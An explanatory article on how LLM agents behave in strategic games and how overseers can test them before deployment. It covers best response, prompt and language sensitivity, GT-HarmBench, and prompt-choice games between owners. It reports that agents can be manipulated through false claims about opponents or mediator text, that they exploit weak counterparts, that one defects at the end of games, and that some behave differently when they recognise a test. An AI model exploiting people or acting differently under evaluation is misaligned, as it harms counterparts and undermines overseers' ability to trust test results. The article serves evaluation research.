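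A smaller fine makes the forecast harder. With a fine of 1.5, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating if the other cooperates (3.5 instead of 3), but less if the other defects (−0.5 instead of 0). Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, and the payoffs don't determine which one will end up defecting. Repeated games often have this problem too, since the same payoffs can support both competitive prices and tacit collusion.

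A best-responder can exploit weaker counterparts, as several reasoning models did against simple rock-paper-scissors bots in Wang and colleagues' study. In a market, that counterpart may be a customer who bargains badly. Anyone who can shape what the agent expects can also manipulate it. Suppose a player in the 11–20 game claims that they always ask for 20. An equilibrium player would ignore the claim, but a best-responder who is convinced by it will ask for 19. The other player can then ask for 18 and collect 38, leaving the best-responder with 19.

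Persuasion doesn't always work, though. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent was told to keep its money, and another asked for some. Across 1,049 games among fifteen agents, which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in how much it gave away, while which agent asked explained about 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Rewording the appeal made no practical difference, but the study tried only one kind of rewording. The instruction to keep the money may also have caused much of the resistance. The most resistant holders refused at the start. Qwen3-8B, a small model, stopped doing this after it was trained to be persuasive, so later training can undo an agent's resistance.

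A forecast based on a correct reading of an agent's beliefs can still be wrong, because the agent may not act on them, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found with older models.

If wording drives an agent's choices, good results under one prompt are weak evidence of good results under another. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models' preferred strategies in repeated games shifted with the language of the prompt. GPT-4o was extremely sensitive to this change, while a Mistral model was stable. A company that tests a GPT-4o agent in English and deploys it in another language may therefore get a strategy that did not appear in testing.

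### One agent, three counterparts

Suppose an agent plays the two-thirds guessing game against ten others, and its prompt describes them as novices, experts or copies of itself. The table is based on the assumption that the best-responder expects novices to guess 50 and experts to guess 0.

| Opponents | Equilibrium player | Best-responder | Agent that follows wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 | about 32 | a number it associates with beginners, perhaps 33 or 22 |
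| Experts | 0 | 0 | probably the textbook answer, 0 |
| Copies of itself | 0 | 0 | hard to say without running it |

The forecast of 32 is only as accurate as the overseer's estimate of what the agent expects novices to guess. If the agent expects 33, its best reply drops to about 21.

No study here tested models against novices, but "human" opponents come closest. In the experiments by Kim and by Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, most models guessed lower against models like themselves than against "human" opponents, which fits the best-responder column.

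A test that doesn't describe the opponent can be misleading. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli gave no description of the other players, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Small 3.2 usually chose 0. An overseer who saw only those results would have taken all three for equilibrium players. When told that the others were human, all three usually stopped after a few steps of reasoning. Testing an agent only against its own copies has the same weakness.

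A false label can also hurt a best-responder. If someone tells it that ten novices are experts, it guesses 0. The novices guess 50, which puts the target at about 30, so the agent loses to all of them.

The overseer can separate the last two columns by telling the agent how its opponents choose, as in the modified rock-paper-scissors game. A best-responder should still guess about 32 if it is told that each novice picks a number from 0 to 100 at random.

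### What people expect of language models

People who face these agents also have to predict what they will do. In the experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, students guessed lower on average against two language models than against two other students. Half lowered their guess, by an average of 18 points, while about 38 percent raised it, by an average of 7. Of the 72 students, 3 chose 0 against other students and 11 chose it against the models.

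Six of those eleven explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four instead expected cooperation, with everyone choosing 0 and sharing the prize. This expectation is odd because the prize was fixed at £3, so cooperating couldn't increase the total.

Practice may explain part of the change, because every student played against people first. In one session, the comparison game against people was the first game students played. Without that session, the average difference shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros seems more robust but also falls just short of significance.

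The students who expected the models to guess 0 were wrong, since both models guessed 50. A guess of 0 still did not lose against two such opponents, but it would have lost against four or more. People who have used newer models may expect them to guess differently.

People change their play when they know they face a model, so records of how people play one another are a poor guide for an overseer trying to predict how they will treat an agent. A model that learned about people from such records may also mispredict how they will play against it.

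### High-stakes games and attempts to improve them

Cobben and colleagues studied high-stakes decisions with GT-HarmBench, a February 2026 test set of 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a database of AI risks. In one, two AI companies each decide whether to rush the release of a system that will run power grids or finish its safety work first. In another, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial each decide whether to explain every risk to patients or pressure them to sign.

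Each of fifteen models played both sides, choosing each side's action in a separate prompt. An outcome counted as good if the two choices gave the highest total payoff.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Good outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defecting is dominant | 47 |
| Battle of the Sexes | both want to match but prefer different options | 47 |
| Stag hunt | cooperating is best only if the other side does too | 57 |
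| Chicken | each gains by going straight if the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result | 77 |
| Coordination | both want to match and don't care on which option | 80 |
| No Conflict | nothing: one choice is best for everyone | 100 |

The overall figure was 61 percent. In the Battle of the Sexes, the models did about as well as a coin toss.

When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, both sides defected about 91 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had cooperated on both sides in 98 percent of the games with stories, but it cooperated in almost none of the games without them. An overseer who had tested it only on the payoffs would have wrongly predicted that it would defect in the stories.

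The model may have had a good reason to change its behavior. A story about autonomous weapons involves people whose lives aren't counted in the two players' payoffs, while in a bare table only points are at stake. If so, the overseer would be wrong to assume that the payoffs cover everything the model takes into account.

Cobben and colleagues then tried five ways to improve the outcomes, using six of the models. Each method added a short text to the prompt that pointed to the cooperative action.

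- Message: the other side says that it will take this action.
- Contract: a binding agreement commits the other side to it.
- Penalties: both sides have signed a contract that punishes any other choice.
- Payment: the other side offers money for it.
- Mediator: a respected third party recommends it.

All five raised the share of good outcomes from a baseline of 62 percent. The mediator helped most, adding 31 points, and contracts helped least, adding 3. But the mediator text told the model which action to take, and that was nearly always the action scored as good, so its gain mostly measures how readily models follow advice from a source that sounds trustworthy. Someone with bad intentions could use the same text to recommend a harmful action, but the experiment didn't test whether models would follow it.

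In Chicken, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6 to 38 percent, and messages raised it to 26 percent. Best response explains why, since an agent that expects the other side to swerve does best by going straight. Both sides received the same assurance that the other would swerve, so both went straight and crashed. Contracts are firmer promises than messages and led to more crashes, as one would expect from agents that reply to what they predict. A contract that actually bound both sides would have prevented the crashes.

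Cooperative models also did worse when paired with other models than with their own copies. The researchers combined the models' separate answers to calculate how different pairs would have fared. Claude Opus 4.5's share of good outcomes fell from 88 percent with its own copy to 67 percent with other models, mostly because its partners defected in prisoner's dilemmas. The models didn't know who their partner was, so Claude could not protect itself.

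### Games between the people who write the prompts

An agent usually works under instructions that somebody else wrote. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) therefore treats the choice of prompt as the real move. The language model turns each prompt into a probability for each action. Two prompts form an equilibrium if neither side could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own prompt. If each side has a finite list of prompts and may pick among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists.

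Suppose two owners send agents into the prisoner's dilemma above, without the fine. The prompt "be fair" makes the model cooperate 90 percent of the time, and the prompt "maximise profit" makes it cooperate 10 percent of the time. The table shows the first owner's average payoff.

| First owner's prompt | Second owner writes "be fair" | Second owner writes "maximise profit" |
|---|---|---|
| "Be fair" | 2.89 | 0.41 |
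| "Maximise profit" | 4.41 | 1.29 |

Each owner does better with the profit prompt whatever the other owner writes, so both choose it and each earns 1.29 instead of 2.89. The model would have cooperated, but its owners face the dilemma themselves when they choose their prompts.

A model that resists such instructions would block this. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Claude stayed cooperative even when the prompt gave it a selfish personality, while GPT-4o followed the prompt. But the owners could still switch to a more obedient model. Liang and Xu treat a firm's choices of provider, capability tier and prompt as three separate decisions, and owners could compete over all three.

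Prompts are also a limited way to choose a strategy. Zhu points out that some strategies may have no prompt that produces them, so against a fixed opponent, the best available prompt can never beat choosing the action probabilities directly. For example, if a model always picks the same action, no prompt will make it play each action equally often.

In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, people repeatedly revised their negotiating agents' instructions, which came close to a real game where each player's strategy is a prompt. An overseer should expect businesses to revise their prompts in the same way, and should test a model with the prompts a self-interested owner would end up writing as well as the developer's default.

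### What tests before deployment should vary

| What to vary | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | no description, a beginner, an expert, a copy, another developer's model | exploitation of weak counterparts, losses to strong ones |
| Payoffs | larger stakes, a different best action | recalled answers, choices that ignore incentives |
| Wording | story or bare table, language, order of options, owner's instructions | behaviour that appears only under some prompts |
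| Length of play | one round, a known last round, an uncertain end | defection once nobody can retaliate |

The length of the game is easy to overlook when designing a test, but a test with no known last round would not have revealed Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection at the end of Affonso's games.

Tests that change one feature at a time can miss behavior that depends on a combination, such as a model exploiting beginners only when its owner's prompt mentions profit. Five opponents, three sets of payoffs, four wordings and three lengths already make 180 combinations, so testers must choose the ones closest to the planned use. They also need to run each one many times, because an agent that fails 6 percent of the time has almost a 5 percent chance of getting through 50 runs without a failure.

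Scripted counterparts make the results easier to interpret. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that when another language model plays the counterpart, the outcome also depends on that model, so it fixes the counterpart's economic behaviour in advance. It also adds a simulated client whom the agent represents, which ordinary games leave out. The client limits what the agent may accept without asking, and in 30 percent of situations tightens those limits partway through.

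Testers also have to repeat all this for every new version. Affonso measured 50.3 percent cooperation in GPT-4o mini and 6.3 percent in GPT-5 mini. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 56.8 percent in version 3. A business that upgraded its agent and relied on old results could have expected far too much cooperation or far too little.

### How far laboratory results carry over

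A sceptic could object that these results are weak evidence about deployed agents. Laboratory games are short and state their payoffs, while a purchasing agent works through long documents with vague goals and a client who changes their mind. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) says it is an open methodological question what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. Claude Opus 4.5 changed its choices when the story was removed, which makes the objection a serious one. Even the GT-HarmBench stories asked for a single piece of advice rather than a series of actions with consequences.

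The laboratory evidence also has gaps. Teo surveyed fifteen studies that compare models with people in games and could rarely extract the size of the difference. None of the studies covered contests in which every side pays but only one wins, although arms races and lobbying closely resemble them.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in 0.34 percent of the reasoning they checked. But they could read only summaries of the reasoning for half of the ten models, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

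Games are more useful for finding out what changes an agent's choice than for predicting how often it will cooperate at work. In a simple game, the experimenter knows the right answer and can change one thing at a time, which is nearly impossible in a real negotiation. Cobben and colleagues add that failures in these games are informative because private information, reputation and timing can't explain them.

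This reply works better for failures than for successes, since an agent that handles a small game well may still go wrong in a long and messy task. Testers can bring the test closer to real use by keeping the deployed agent's prompt, tools and documents, and changing only the counterpart or the incentives. Some results seem to carry over, at least between games, as Shadarevian and colleagues' ranking did from cards to negotiation. A company could check against its own records whether such a ranking predicts what happens with real customers and money.
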